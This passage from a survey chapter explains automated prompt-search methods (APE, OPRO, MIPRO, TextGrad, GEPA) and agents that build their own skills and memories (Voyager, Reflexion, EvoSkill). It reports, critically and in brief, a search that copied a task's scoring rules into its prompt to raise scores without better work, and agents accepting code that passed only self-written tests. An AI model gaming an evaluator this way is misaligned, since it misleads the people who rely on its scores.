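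AutoML-Zero searched for learning algorithms but came no closer to self-improvement. Real and colleagues cite early work by Lenat and Schmidhuber on programs that improve themselves, and state that they dropped the requirement of self-reference. Their evolved programs classify images and do not affect the evolutionary search.

Population-based training is closer to self-improvement. The agents' results determine which settings are kept, and those settings control how the same agents learn next. The rules for copying and changing settings stay fixed, however, so the method can find a better learning rate but cannot improve how it searches for one.

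## Prompts tuned by search

A search can improve a learning rate in small steps, because a rate of 0.00036 usually works about as well as one of 0.0003. Prompts offer no such steps, because two instructions that mean the same to a person can get very different results from a model. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) added remarks about honey, dolphins and the length of the Nile to an instruction for solving competition math problems, without changing the task. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, and most of its responses ended with the placeholder for the final answer instead of an answer.

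Gradients don't help much either, because words are discrete and companies often give access to the text a model produces but not its weights. The survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) explains that systems combining several model calls and tools are not differentiable, so ordinary backpropagation can't train them as a whole.

But text has two advantages for a search. A language model can write sensible candidates from the start, whereas AutoML-Zero had to find rare working programs among millions of useless ones. A failed run also leaves a written record that a model can read to suggest a fix. Early prompt searches relied on the first advantage, and later ones use both.

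### Automatic Prompt Engineer and OPRO

Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which Yongchao Zhou and colleagues presented in 2022, works much like random search. It gives a language model some inputs with their correct outputs, such as "hot" with "cold" and "tall" with "short", and prompts it for an instruction that could have produced those outputs. The model might output "Write the opposite of the word." APE collects many such instructions, scores each by how often a model that follows it gets other examples right, and keeps the best. It can also generate variations on the best candidates, but Chen (2026) points out in *Simplicity Goes Far* that this extra search stopped helping within a few rounds and that APE leaves it off by default.

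APE's basic version doesn't use the scores of earlier instructions when it generates new ones. In 2023, Chengrun Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced OPRO ("optimization by prompting"), which keeps a list of past instructions with their scores and includes the best of them in each request for new ones. The language model takes the place of the surrogate in Bayesian optimization, since it has to infer from the list what might work next.

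On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, OPRO found the instruction "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." With it, Google's PaLM 2-L model solved 80.2% of the problems, compared with 71.8% for the well-known "Let's think step by step." "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, and an instruction combining it with "Let's think step by step" scored 49.4%, lower than either alone. A list of scores can therefore mislead a model that looks for what good instructions have in common. The list also doesn't show which problems the model being tested got wrong, or why.

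### EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder

EvoPrompt, which Qingyan Guo and colleagues presented in 2023, uses a language model to alter prompts. Regularized evolution altered networks at random, but random changes to a prompt's words would mostly produce nonsense. EvoPrompt keeps a population of prompts, picks two, favoring high scorers, and asks the model to combine them and then alter the result. The best of the old and new prompts form the next population. A second version adapts differential evolution, a numerical method that adds the difference between two candidates to a third. The model finds where two prompts differ, rewrites those parts, and works them into the best prompt so far.

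People wrote the instructions that tell EvoPrompt's model how to alter a prompt. Promptbreeder, which Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues at Google DeepMind also presented in 2023, evolves such instructions along with the prompts. Each member of its population has task prompts and a "mutation prompt", which describes how to change them. The program draws two members, tests both on a batch of training questions, and replaces the loser with an altered copy of the winner. Some alterations rewrite the mutation prompt itself. Mutation prompts are not scored directly, so they spread only if the task prompts they accompany keep winning.

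Schmidhuber proposed in 1987 that evolution should search for better ways of evolving. Promptbreeder does this with one extra level, and Fernando and colleagues found that results usually got worse when they removed the self-referential parts. This is evidence that changing the mutation prompts helps within a run. To test whether the search had become a better improver in Luo and colleagues' sense, researchers could give the original and evolved mutation prompts the same budget on new tasks. Even if the evolved prompts did better, the search can't change the instruction for rewriting mutation prompts, which people wrote.

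### DSPy and MIPRO

APE, OPRO, EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder mainly tune prompts for a single task given to one model, but many programs chain several model calls. DSPy, a programming framework that Omar Khattab and colleagues presented in 2023, treats the prompts in such a program as settings to tune. The developer specifies what each call receives and returns, for example that it takes a question and returns a search query, and DSPy builds the prompt.

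DSPy's early optimizers tuned the worked examples in each prompt. They ran the program on training questions, kept the runs that ended in a good answer, and saved each call's inputs and outputs. These records became examples for later prompts, so nobody had to write example search queries by hand. The optimizers then tried random sets of examples and kept the best set.

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) added instructions to the search. Its method, MIPRO, collects sets of examples as before. It then has a language model write several instructions for each call, based on summaries of the data and the program and on some of the examples. Finally, it uses TPE, the AutoML method that compares where good and bad results lie, to choose one instruction and one set of examples for every call. MIPRO runs TPE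 through Optuna, an existing library for tuning hyperparameters, so it reuses AutoML code as well as an AutoML method.

### A worked example

Suppose a program answers questions that need two documents. It searches with the question, summarizes the first document it finds, and makes two more model calls. The *query* call takes the question and the summary and writes a second search query. The *answer* call takes everything found and writes the reply. One training question asks for the 2011 population of the archipelago that includes the Portuguese parish of Curral das Freiras, but the first document covers only the parish.

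MIPRO runs the untuned program on 40 training questions, of which it gets 14 right. From these 14 runs it builds two sets of examples for each call. It also has two instructions for each call:

- For *query*: "Write a search query" (plain) or "Search for what the summary leaves out" (missing).
- For *answer*: "Answer the question" (plain) or "Reply with only a name, date or number" (short).

With two instructions and two example sets for each of two calls, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. MIPRO scores each one it tries on a fresh batch of ten training questions. The results here are invented:

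| Trial | Query instruction | Query examples | Answer instruction | Answer examples | Correct out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | plain | set 1 | plain | set 1 | 3 |
| 2 | missing | set 1 | plain | set 2 | 5 |
| 3 | plain | set 2 | short | set 1 | 4 |
| 4 | missing | set 2 | short | set 2 | 7 |
| 5 | plain | set 1 | short | set 2 | 4 |
| 6 | missing | set 2 | plain | set 1 | 6 |
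| 7 | missing | set 2 | short | set 1 | 8 |
| 8 | missing | set 2 | plain | set 2 | 5 |
| 9 | missing | set 2 | short | set 2 | 5 |

After six trials, suppose TPE counts trials 4 and 6 as good and the other four as bad. Both good trials use the "missing" instruction and set 2 for *query*, while only one bad trial uses that instruction and only one uses that set. TPE therefore favors both. Each option for *answer* appears in half of the good trials and half of the bad ones, so there is no reason yet to prefer any of them. Trials 7 to 9 keep the favored *query* options and vary the rest. (The version of TPE in MIPRO also takes into account how choices work together.)

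If a program is right 57% of the time, its score on a batch of ten questions will typically be off by about 16 percentage points. So every few trials, MIPRO takes the combination with the best average small-batch score and tests it on the full training set, here 200 questions. After trial 6 this is the combination from trial 4, which gets 118 right (59%). After trial 9 it is the one from trial 7, which gets 110 right (55%). MIPRO returns the combination from trial 4, although the one from trial 7 had the better small-batch score.

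The nine trials and two full tests took 490 runs of the program, while testing all 16 combinations in full would have taken 3,200. Even a difference of 59% to 55% could be due to chance, and the search picked the higher score, so the developer still needs held-out questions to measure how good the program is.

### What MIPRO's parts contributed

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested MIPRO on seven tasks. In most tests, Llama-3-8B, a small open model, performed the tasks and GPT-3.5 wrote the instructions. They ran each method five times per task. The table gives average test scores, in percent, for six of the tasks.

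| Task | Untuned | Instructions only (MIPRO) | Examples only (random search) | Both (MIPRO) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotPotQA, questions that need two articles | 36.1 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| HotPotQA with added rules for the answer's format | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| HoVer, finding evidence for claims | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
| ScoNe, logic puzzles with negation | 69.1 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
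| Iris, classifying flowers | 40.9 | 36.4 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
| Heart disease, diagnosis | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

Good examples brought most of the improvement, and random search was enough to find them. Choosing examples with Bayesian optimization worked better than random search on ScoNe, but made no significant difference on HotPotQA or HoVer. Instructions mattered most on the version of HotPotQA with special format rules, since a few examples can't show every rule.

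A variant called MIPRO++ also tunes how it asks a model to propose instructions, including whether to show that model a summary of the data. With instructions only, this raised the score on ScoNe from 71.5% to 75.7% and on HotPotQA from 36.8% to 39.3%, but made little difference on HoVer. People had decided which settings it could change, as they had with the AutoML tools that tuned themselves.

### Credit assignment and TextGrad

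Before tuning, the program in the example might reply with the population of the parish. The run would score zero, but you can't tell from the score which call was at fault. The *query* call caused the mistake by searching for the parish again, and the *answer* call correctly reported what its documents contained. Deciding which step caused a failure is called credit assignment, a problem Samuel had also faced with his checkers program.

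The simplest solution is to change one call at a time and see whether the whole program improves. In Opsahl-Ong and colleagues' early experiments, this worked no better than the alternatives and took much longer. It can also miss improvements, because a better search query won't help if the call that writes the answer ignores the document it finds. MIPRO instead runs many trials and estimates which choices tend to go with high scores. When DSPy collects examples, it treats every step of a successful run as good. This can go wrong, for instance when a model answers correctly from memory after a useless search.

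TextGrad, which Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses written criticism to improve prompts. A model first criticizes the final answer, for example "This is the parish, and the question asks for the archipelago." For each earlier step, a model then reads that criticism together with the step's input and output and writes how the output should have differed. The criticism passes backward through the program, as error signals do in backpropagation, until each prompt has some of its own. A model then rewrites the prompts to address it. Unlike a derivative, which is a mathematical fact about the program, a criticism can be mistaken, so the new prompts still need testing.

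Criticism can also reach the wrong step. If an *answer* call is blamed for missing documents, its prompt might gain an instruction to guess. *TextResNet* (2026) tries to prevent this by separating criticism of the component itself from criticism of other components. The model that rewrites the prompt is told to ignore the latter.

In Ma, Zhao and colleagues' *JUDGEFLOW* (2026), a language model judge ranks the parts of a program by their responsibility for each failed run, with 1 for the most responsible. The method adds up each part's ranks over all failures and revises the part with the lowest total. If the *query* call ranks first in seven of ten failures and second in three, its total is 13, while the *answer* call's is 17. Adding up the ranks reduces the effect of single misjudgments, though it wouldn't correct a judge that consistently ranks the wrong part first. *Optimas* (2025) instead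 learns a separate reward for each part and uses it to guide changes to that part, so the whole system doesn't have to run every time.

It may be possible to tune each call separately. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote ten prompts for each of two steps and tested all 100 pairs on 30 examples per task, using three tasks and two models. If the best prompt for one step depended on the prompt for the other, some pairs should have done better or worse than the separate effects of their two prompts predicted. The team found no significant effect of this kind in any of the six combinations of task and model. Picking the best prompt for each step separately came within 3.3 points of the best pair. The programs had only two steps, and the prompts were general variations in strategy and tone, so the result may not hold where one call must follow a format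 that the next one requires.

### GEPA

Agrawal and colleagues designed GEPA (from "genetic" and "Pareto") to use the written record of each run. It keeps a pool of candidates, each a full set of prompts for the program, and repeats four steps:

1. *Choose a parent.* GEPA picks a candidate from the pool by the rule explained below.
2. *Run it.* The program answers three training questions with the parent's prompts. GEPA records the inputs, outputs and reasoning of each call, and collects a score and written feedback, such as a list of relevant documents that the program hasn't found.
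3. *Reflect.* GEPA picks one call, taking each in turn. A language model reads its prompt, the records and the feedback, works out what went wrong, and writes a new prompt.
4. *Test.* The program answers the same three questions with the new prompt. If its score improves, GEPA tests it on a full validation set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the validation set.

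If the search always revised the candidate with the best average, it could get stuck improving one idea. GEPA therefore looks at each validation question separately. Suppose three candidates have these scores on three questions:

| Candidate | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

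A is best on two questions and B on one, so GEPA picks A as the parent two times in three and B one time in three. It never picks C, which has the best average but leads on no question. C would still win if the search ended now. This is a form of Pareto selection, which keeps candidates that are best in some respect instead of ranking them all by a single score. On four tasks, GEPA with Pareto selection improved the average score by 12.4 points over the untuned program. The gain was 6.1 points when GEPA always revised the best candidate and 5.1 when it kept the top four.

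For a program much like the one in the worked example, the search began with a one-line instruction to produce a query from the question and the summary. GEPA's final prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini fills most of a page. It explains that the first document often covers only one part of the question and that the query should target the missing part. It includes an example where the summary gives the population of a small parish and the right query is about the whole Madeira archipelago.

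When an agent keeps a better prompt, its scaffold has changed lastingly, so if the same model performs the task and writes the revisions, the system has improved itself. But GEPA does not get better at revising prompts, because the instruction that tells the model how to reflect stays the same.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning and MIPRO

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. GRPO has the model attempt the same question several times, 12 in this comparison, and makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. They also tested MIPROv2, a newer version of MIPRO, with about as many runs as GEPA, where a run is one scored attempt by the whole program at one question. The table gives test scores in percent for Qwen3 8B, a small open model.

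| Task | Untuned | GRPO (24,000 runs) | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench, following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA, protecting private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025, competition math | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
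| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks with far fewer runs. GRPO scored higher on AIME, but the gap was equivalent to fewer than two of the test's 30 problems (each tried five times).

GEPA received more information than GRPO. On HotpotQA, GEPA's feedback listed the relevant documents still missing after each search, while GRPO received only a numerical score at the end. The count of runs also leaves out GEPA's reflection calls. GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA in 24,000 runs, so other settings might have worked better, although the team tried several by hand. In the main tests, GRPO trained only a small set of added weights, but a check on HoVer that trained all the weights showed a similar gap. The experiment is good evidence that prompt search can learn from fewer attempts when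 detailed feedback is available, but it doesn't show how much of GEPA's advantage comes from its search and how much from the feedback.

On GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA averaged 65.2%, compared with 58.7% for MIPROv2, 59.1% for TextGrad and 53.0% for the untuned program. The comparison with TextGrad is more informative because TextGrad used the same data and budget as GEPA, and nearly the same written feedback. GEPA's six-point lead must therefore come mostly from its search method. MIPROv2 uses only scores, so its lower result may be partly due to having less information.

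### Repeat tests in 2026

Chen reran GEPA and MIPROv2 on the same six benchmarks. GEPA still scored higher, with 62.5% to MIPROv2's 57.6% on Qwen3 8B and 61.1% to 56.9% on GPT-4.1 Mini. *SecureForge* (2026) also found that GEPA was significantly better than MIPRO at reducing security flaws in generated code.

Chen focused mainly on a simpler search that follows APE's method. It shows a model random training examples, asks for a prompt, scores the prompt on a small validation set and keeps the best one found. This search averaged 62.1% with Qwen3 8B and 61.1% with GPT-4.1 Mini, about the same as GEPA, and used fewer than half as many runs. GEPA did better on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math with both models, and the simple search did better on IFBench, HoVer and PUPA.

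The tie depends partly on how Chen set the budgets. The simple search did poorly on HoVer with 620 runs, so Chen gave it 7,068 and used that result. With the original HoVer scores, the simple search would have averaged about 59.9% and 59.6%, somewhat behind GEPA. Chen also did each experiment only once. The results still suggest that much of GEPA's gain comes from proposing prompts and picking the best, and that reflection helps most when a program has to reason or search in several steps.

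Other teams got mixed results. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, tested GEPA on two newer models. On MATH-500, it raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 82.8% to 90.4% with Qwen3.8-27B. On HotpotQA, it brought no improvement with either model, and with Qwen the search returned the original prompt. But this version of HotpotQA gave the models the paragraphs, which Agrawal and colleagues' program had to find, so the test did not include the step that GEPA had improved in the example about Madeira.

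Giummarra and colleagues also estimated how much a search can seem to gain by luck. If it tests k prompts on n questions and none is really better than the original, the best will still appear better by roughly

(σ/√n) · √(2 ln k)

where σ is the typical spread, from question to question, of the difference between a new prompt's score and the original's. In the DeepSeek run on HotpotQA, GEPA tested nine candidates on 100 questions, and σ was 18 points. Luck alone could therefore produce an apparent gain of about 3.8 points. GEPA's validation gain was 1.3, and on the test questions it became a loss of 0.8, too small to be significant. On MATH-500 the validation gain was 6.0 points, compared with an estimate of 3.4 for luck, and most of it carried over to the test.

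Zhang and colleagues tested APE, OPRO, EvoPrompt, Promptbreeder, a DSPy-style search and their own method, giving each about 100 candidate prompts. Over four tasks and three repeats with Claude Haiku 4.5, 49% of the 72 runs scored below the untuned prompt. Each search had only 20 training questions, so it could easily pick a prompt that did well by chance. But on one task, which was to judge the quality of answers, all six methods beat the untuned prompt on average, and the best raised the score from 68.0 to 74.8. That task required a structured assessment in a particular format that Haiku could produce but didn't use by default.

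Several of the gains elsewhere have a similar explanation. Much of DeepSeek's improvement on MATH-500 came from stating its final answer in a form the scoring program could read. Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, found no significant gains from four kinds of prompt search on the reasoning model qwen3.8-flash. Most of their searches were very small, but in a larger test on difficult science questions, GEPA also failed to find a better prompt in 28 attempts. With GPT-6, however, they found a clear gain from GEPA on a financial analysis task, of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. They attribute about a quarter of that gain to GEPA working out the scoring rules from its feedback and copying them into the prompt, which raises the score without necessarily improving the analysis.

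The effects vary even more with teams of agents. *MAS-PromptBench* (Bai and Shi, 2026) extended GEPA to tune each agent's prompt in turn, using the team's result and the agent's own records. Single agents improved on all five tasks in one comparison. Changes for teams ranged from a gain of 24 points to a loss of 16, depending on the task and on how the agents worked together. Larger teams were harder to improve, as one would expect if credit assignment gets harder with more agents.

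A tuned prompt may also suit only the model it was tuned for. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts GEPA had tuned for Qwen3 8B still raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by nine points. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), however, prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3.2 worked very well on that model but did worse than hand-written prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both algebra and science. An agent that switches to a new model may therefore need to retune its prompts.

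## Tools, skills and memories that agents write for themselves

A better prompt changes how an agent approaches a task, but the agent still has to work out every step each time. If an agent needed 20 steps to find out how to export a report from a website, it could save those steps as a program, or at least write down where the export button is. Reinforcement learning researchers developed a theory of such reusable routines in the 1990s.

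### Options: a routine treated as one action

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, called these routines options. An option has three parts: the states in which the agent may start it, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule that gives the chance of stopping in each state. A robot might start "go to the door" anywhere in a room and stop when it reaches the door. The policy responds to what happens on the way, so the robot can walk around a chair. An ordinary action is an option that always stops after one step. A 1998 report with the same main title gives examples ranging from twitching a muscle to traveling to a distant city. People can supply the options, or the agent can learn them.

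The agent then chooses among options as it would among actions. Because options take different amounts of time, the result is a semi-Markov decision process, a version of the usual setting in which time between decisions can vary. The agent can learn the value Q(s, o) of starting option o in state s with the update

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ · max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

Here k is the number of steps the option took, s′ is the state where it stopped, and the maximum is over the options available there. This is temporal-difference learning, as in TD-Gammon, except that each update spans k steps. Suppose γ is 0.9 and neither of two options brings any reward while it runs. One takes ten steps and ends in a state worth 10, so its value is 0.9¹⁰ × 10 ≈ 3.5. The other takes three steps and ends in a state worth 4, so its value is 0.9³ × 4 ≈ 2.9, and the agent should pick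 the longer option.

Well-chosen options speed up learning because the agent has fewer decisions to make. They don't raise the highest reward it could earn, since it could take the same actions one at a time.

### Tools, memories and skills

*EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that misreads the Treasury bond price 99.16 as a decimal. In bond notation, the digits after the point are 32nds, so the price is 99 + 16/32 = 99.5. The agent could keep this lesson in several forms.

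- A *tool* is something the agent can call that runs outside the model and returns a result, such as a function that turns "99.16" into 99.5.
- A *memory* is a record that the system puts back into the model's prompt, such as "These bond prices are in 32nds." The model still has to do the conversion.
- A *skill* is a reusable way of doing some kind of task. Here it would include recognizing the notation, converting the price and checking that the last two digits are between 00 and 31.

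"Tool" and "memory" describe how the agent stores something, while "skill" describes what it has learned to do, so the same skill can take the form of a tool, a memory or both. Ren and colleagues add that a skill can also be stored in the model's weights. They compare skills that act on a task to options in reinforcement learning, and distinguish them from "meta-level" skills, which act on the agent itself. A procedure for writing new tools is a meta-level skill.

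### Voyager's library of programs

In *Voyager* (2023), Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built an agent that plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make things from them. The agent has no fixed goal and tries to discover as much as it can. *VoyagerVision* (2025) extends the agent and divides its work among three roles, with a language model playing all three.

The curriculum role proposes the next task, based on what the agent is carrying and what is nearby. The action role writes a JavaScript program for the task, using commands that control a Minecraft character. After the program runs, the critic role checks the result. The critic might find that the agent can't make an iron sword because it has too little iron, or that the task was to make a copper sword, which doesn't exist in the game. If the task failed, the action role revises the program using this criticism and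 any error messages. If the task succeeded, Voyager saves the program in its library.

For a later task, Voyager searches the library for programs whose descriptions resemble what the task requires. New programs can call old ones, so a program for making a pickaxe can use the one for collecting wood. The agent also used the library to solve unfamiliar tasks in a new Minecraft world. When the team removed the library, the agent's progress leveled off in the later stages of the game.

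A saved program is much like an option because it runs for many game steps, can respond to what happens in the game, and stops when it returns. But Voyager doesn't learn a value for each program, as an agent with options would. It finds candidates by the similarity of their descriptions, and the language model chooses among them. *Voyager* calls its skills "temporally extended", the standard term in research on options, which suggests the team knew that work but doesn't show that they built on it.

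Voyager improves itself by the definition used here, because its own play adds lasting parts to its scaffold. Early programs also make later ones easier to write. But the instructions for proposing tasks, writing programs and judging results stay the same, so Voyager doesn't improve how it acquires skills.

### One model makes tools for another

*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (2023) saves routines mainly to reduce cost. A strong model such as GPT-4 writes a Python function for a kind of request, and a cheaper model such as GPT-3.5 Turbo uses it on later requests of the same kind. For example, if many people ask when a group of colleagues can meet, the strong model can write a function that finds times when everyone is free. The cheaper model then only has to pass the colleagues' calendars to the function.

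This saves money only if the request comes up often enough. Suppose an answer from the cheap model costs a tenth as much as one from the strong model, and writing the tool costs as much as 20 strong-model answers. Taking the cost of one strong-model answer as the unit, n requests cost 20 + 0.1n with the tool and n without it, so the tool saves money from the 23rd request.

A third component, the dispatcher, searches the existing tools for one that suits a new request. The survey *LLM With Tools* (2024) warns that this gets harder as tools accumulate, because their descriptions may no longer fit in the prompt and the model may choose less accurately. It suggests searching for a few relevant tools first, as Voyager does with its programs.

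### Does a new tool change the decision problem?

Classical reinforcement learning assumes a fixed set of actions, so it doesn't cover an agent that gains a new tool. It doesn't cover one that gains a new memory either, because the memory changes what the model sees before it acts. Ren and colleagues conclude that an agent that revises its scaffold changes its decision problem as well as its policy. For example, an agent that can only read web pages can't book a flight until it has a booking tool, however good its policy is.

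One can object that all this fits into one larger, fixed problem. The state can include the agent's tools and memories as well as the outside world, and "write a tool" can be one of the actions from the start. Writing a tool then moves the agent to a state in which it can call that tool. The theory already allows different actions in different states, so the larger problem doesn't change. The self-modifying agent that Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering built in 1997 worked this way, since its actions included IncProb, the instruction that changed its policy.

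The objection seems correct as mathematics, and it is especially strong for tools that agents write themselves. If an agent can already write and run Python, a new Python function is only an option built from actions it already had. A booking tool adds something new if it comes with access the agent couldn't have obtained alone, but then somebody else has changed the problem.

But the larger problem is hard to work with. Its states include every possible collection of tools and memories, so the agent hardly ever returns to the same state and can't learn that state's value from repeated visits. A tool may also become useful only many tasks later, so reward has to be added up over the agent's whole life. Ren and colleagues' description is more practical for comparing two versions of an agent on separate tasks.

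Self-written tools can also help an agent more than the theory of options implies. In the formula above, an option that takes 20 steps counts as 20 steps. But a test with a limit of 30 steps may count a tool call as one step, so a tool that replaces 20 steps can bring a task within the limit.

### Reflexion: learning from written self-criticism

*Reflexion* (Shinn and colleagues, 2023) calls its method "verbal reinforcement learning" and stores advice instead of programs. An *actor* attempts the task, an *evaluator* scores the attempt, and a *self-reflection* model writes down what went wrong. The actor then tries again with these notes in its prompt. The evaluator may be a simple rule, a language model or a set of tests, depending on the task. The memory usually holds only the last one to three notes.

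In one example, an agent in a simulated room has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It opens several drawers, finds a mug on desk 1 and picks it up. The lamp is also on desk 1, but the agent goes to desk 2 and tries to use a lamp there. Nothing happens, and the attempt fails. In its reflection, the agent concludes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and notes that the lamp is on desk 1. On the second attempt, it goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug and turns on the lamp.

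Shinn and colleagues present this as a correction of inefficient planning, but the order of the steps wasn't really the problem. The agent had found the mug right next to the lamp, and it took the mug first again on the second attempt. The reflection probably helped because it included the lamp's location. A reflection can therefore help even if its explanation of the failure is wrong.

Reflexion resembles reinforcement learning in that the agent tries a task, receives an outcome and behaves differently next time. Shinn and colleagues define the policy as the model together with its memory, so a new reflection changes the policy even though the weights stay the same. Reflexion also drew partly on reinforcement learning research. Shinn and colleagues write that the memory was inspired by earlier work in which Ethan Brooks and colleagues carried out policy iteration, a classic reinforcement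 learning method, by putting past experience in a model's prompt.

In an experiment on 50 hard programming problems in the language Rust, Reflexion improved on GPT-4 only when the agent both ran tests and wrote reflections. GPT-4 alone solved 60% of the problems, and Reflexion solved 68%. When the agent reflected without running tests, it solved only 52%, because it couldn't tell whether a program already worked and sometimes broke a correct one. With tests but no written reflection, it solved 60%, the same as GPT-4 alone.

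In other ways, Reflexion is unlike standard reinforcement learning. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the agent loses what it has learned if its notes are deleted. It also doesn't learn to estimate the value of a state or an action; Shinn and colleagues leave "value learning in natural language" to future work. And a reflection may be based on a single failure, whereas REINFORCE averages over many trials so that luck mostly cancels out. How well Reflexion works depends on how well the model can already explain its mistakes. With StarChat-beta, a weaker model, accuracy on a set of Python problems was 26% with or without Reflexion.

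Reflexion works well on some tasks. With up to 12 further attempts, the agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks, while an agent that retried without reflecting stopped improving after six or seven attempts. On an online shopping task, however, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts because the reflections weren't helping. The agent can also accept faulty code because it passes tests the agent wrote itself. On one set of Python problems, 16% of the programs that passed those tests were wrong, and Reflexion scored 77%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone.

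Researchers disagree about whether Reflexion is self-improvement. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists it among methods for recursive self-improvement. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes to a system's state, including its external memory, from extra computation that leaves no lasting change. Reflexion has features of both, because its notes outlast an attempt but are used only to retry the same task. By the definition used here, it would be self-improvement only if the notes also helped with later tasks.

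### ReasoningBank: lessons for other tasks

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent a memory that carries lessons from one task to others. The memory starts empty and grows as the agent works through a series of tasks, mostly on websites.

1. *Retrieve.* The system turns the new task into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the most similar past task, and adds the lessons from that task to the prompt. The model has to state at each step whether it wants to use them.
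2. *Judge.* After the attempt, a language model decides whether it succeeded, without seeing the correct answer.
3. *Extract.* A model writes up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. After a success it explains what worked, and after a failure it explains how to avoid the mistake.
4. *Store.* The system adds the lessons to the bank.

In one shopping task, the agent typed a vague search and got a long list of mostly irrelevant products. The lessons from this failure were to write more precise searches and to use the site's filters. The agent could apply these lessons to other products because the extraction prompt asks for general advice and forbids naming particular websites or searches.

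Another case shows the benefit of a stored lesson more clearly. An agent without memory was asked for the date of a customer's first purchase. It looked only at the table of recent orders and gave the latest date. When its prompt included a lesson from earlier work, the agent opened the full order history and found the correct date.

ReasoningBank doesn't test lessons before storing them, and it never deletes any. Its judge was right only 73% of the time on shopping tasks, so some lessons must come from failures that it labeled as successes. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different quality and found that results changed little between 70% and 90% accuracy. Perhaps advice such as "use the filters" is useful even when the attempt behind it failed. Adding more lessons to the prompt did more harm than using a less accurate judge. On the same tasks, the agent did best with lessons from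 one past task and steadily worse with lessons from two, three and four.

In an extension, the agent attempts the same task several times, and a model compares the attempts before writing the lessons. GRPO also uses differences between attempts, but to update the model's weights.

### EvoSkill: testing a skill before keeping it

Alzubi and colleagues' system, EvoSkill, stores each skill as a folder. The folder contains a short description of when to use the skill and a text file of instructions, and may also include scripts to run. The agent sees only the descriptions at first and opens the instructions when it needs them, so it can have many skills without filling its prompt.

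One of its skills came from a set of questions that are hard to answer by web search. The skill's file includes an example of the mistake it should prevent, so we can trace a lesson through the system. Suppose a question asks how much of a country has 2G mobile coverage.

The agent finds that an International Telecommunication Union database has this figure. Its error is telling the user to query the database instead of looking up the figure itself, and the answer counts as wrong.

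A second agent, the proposer, diagnoses the failure by reading the record of the attempt, the correct answer, and a log of all earlier proposals and their scores. It concludes that the first agent gives up too early, so it proposes a new skill. If an existing skill should have prevented the mistake, the proposer suggests a change to that skill instead.

A third agent, the skill builder, writes the folder. One rule in it requires the agent to try any source that should contain the answer before reporting that it can't find the answer. Other rules require at least three independent sources and a search for each possible meaning of an ambiguous term.

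EvoSkill tests a new skill by running the agent with it on validation questions. By default, it keeps the three best versions of the agent, and a new version has to beat the worst of them to replace it.

Alzubi and colleagues gave the finished skill, unchanged, to an agent working on BrowseComp, a different set of web search questions. The agent answered 48.8% of 128 questions correctly with the skill and 43.5% without it, a difference of about seven questions.

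This test is not very strict, because EvoSkill keeps every new version until it has three, and after that it can still keep a version that is worse than the one it came from. The validation set can also be very small. In an experiment with Treasury documents it had 17 questions, so each question changed the share of correct answers by about six percentage points. Alzubi and colleagues call the group of best versions a Pareto frontier, but EvoSkill ranks them by a single score. In GEPA, that approach worked less well than real Pareto selection.

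EvoSkill improves itself by the definition used here, although it needs people to supply correct answers. It may also get better at improving, because the log of earlier proposals helps the proposer avoid repeating mistakes. Researchers could test this by giving the proposer the same failures with and without the log and comparing the resulting skills, as in the first part of Luo and colleagues' test for recursion. The skill builder also follows a meta-level skill, which is a guide to writing good skills. People wrote that guide, and the published experiments don't describe EvoSkill revising it.

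### New lessons can get in the way of old ones

A neural network can forget what it learned before when it learns something new, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Voyager's library reduces this problem because adding a new program doesn't change the saved ones. Written advice offers less protection because all of it may end up in the same prompt, where new advice can interfere with old advice.

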